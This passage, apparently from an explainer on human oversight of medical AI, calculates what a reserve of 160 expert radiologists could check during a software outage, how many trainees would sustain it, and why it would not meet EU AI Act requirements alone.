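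The same 160 experts could check very few individual patients' results. A country with 40 million scans a year would need over 4,000 radiologists, each reading 40 scans a day, to read them all. If the software failed for a week, the 160 experts could read about 4% of that week's scans. They would also probably miss rare failures, since an error that affects one scan in 10,000 would appear about once in a sample of 9,500.

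A reserve therefore suits fields where most of the danger comes from errors that an AI system repeats across many cases, and where work can wait during an outage. It is a poor fit for emergency medicine, and it would not satisfy European law by itself. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for health facilities, explains that each hospital has to assign its own overseers.

The reserve would also need a steady supply of new members. With careers of 30 years, about five of the 160 would retire each year. If training took ten years and half of the trainees failed to reach the required standard, the country would need about 11 new trainees a year and more than 100 in training at any time. Lovett points out that recruitment only moves existing experts between employers, so a government would have to start training replacements before a shortage appeared. It also could not choose the best 160 from thousands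 of practising radiologists, as it could today, because by then few people outside the reserve would have learned to read a scan without AI.
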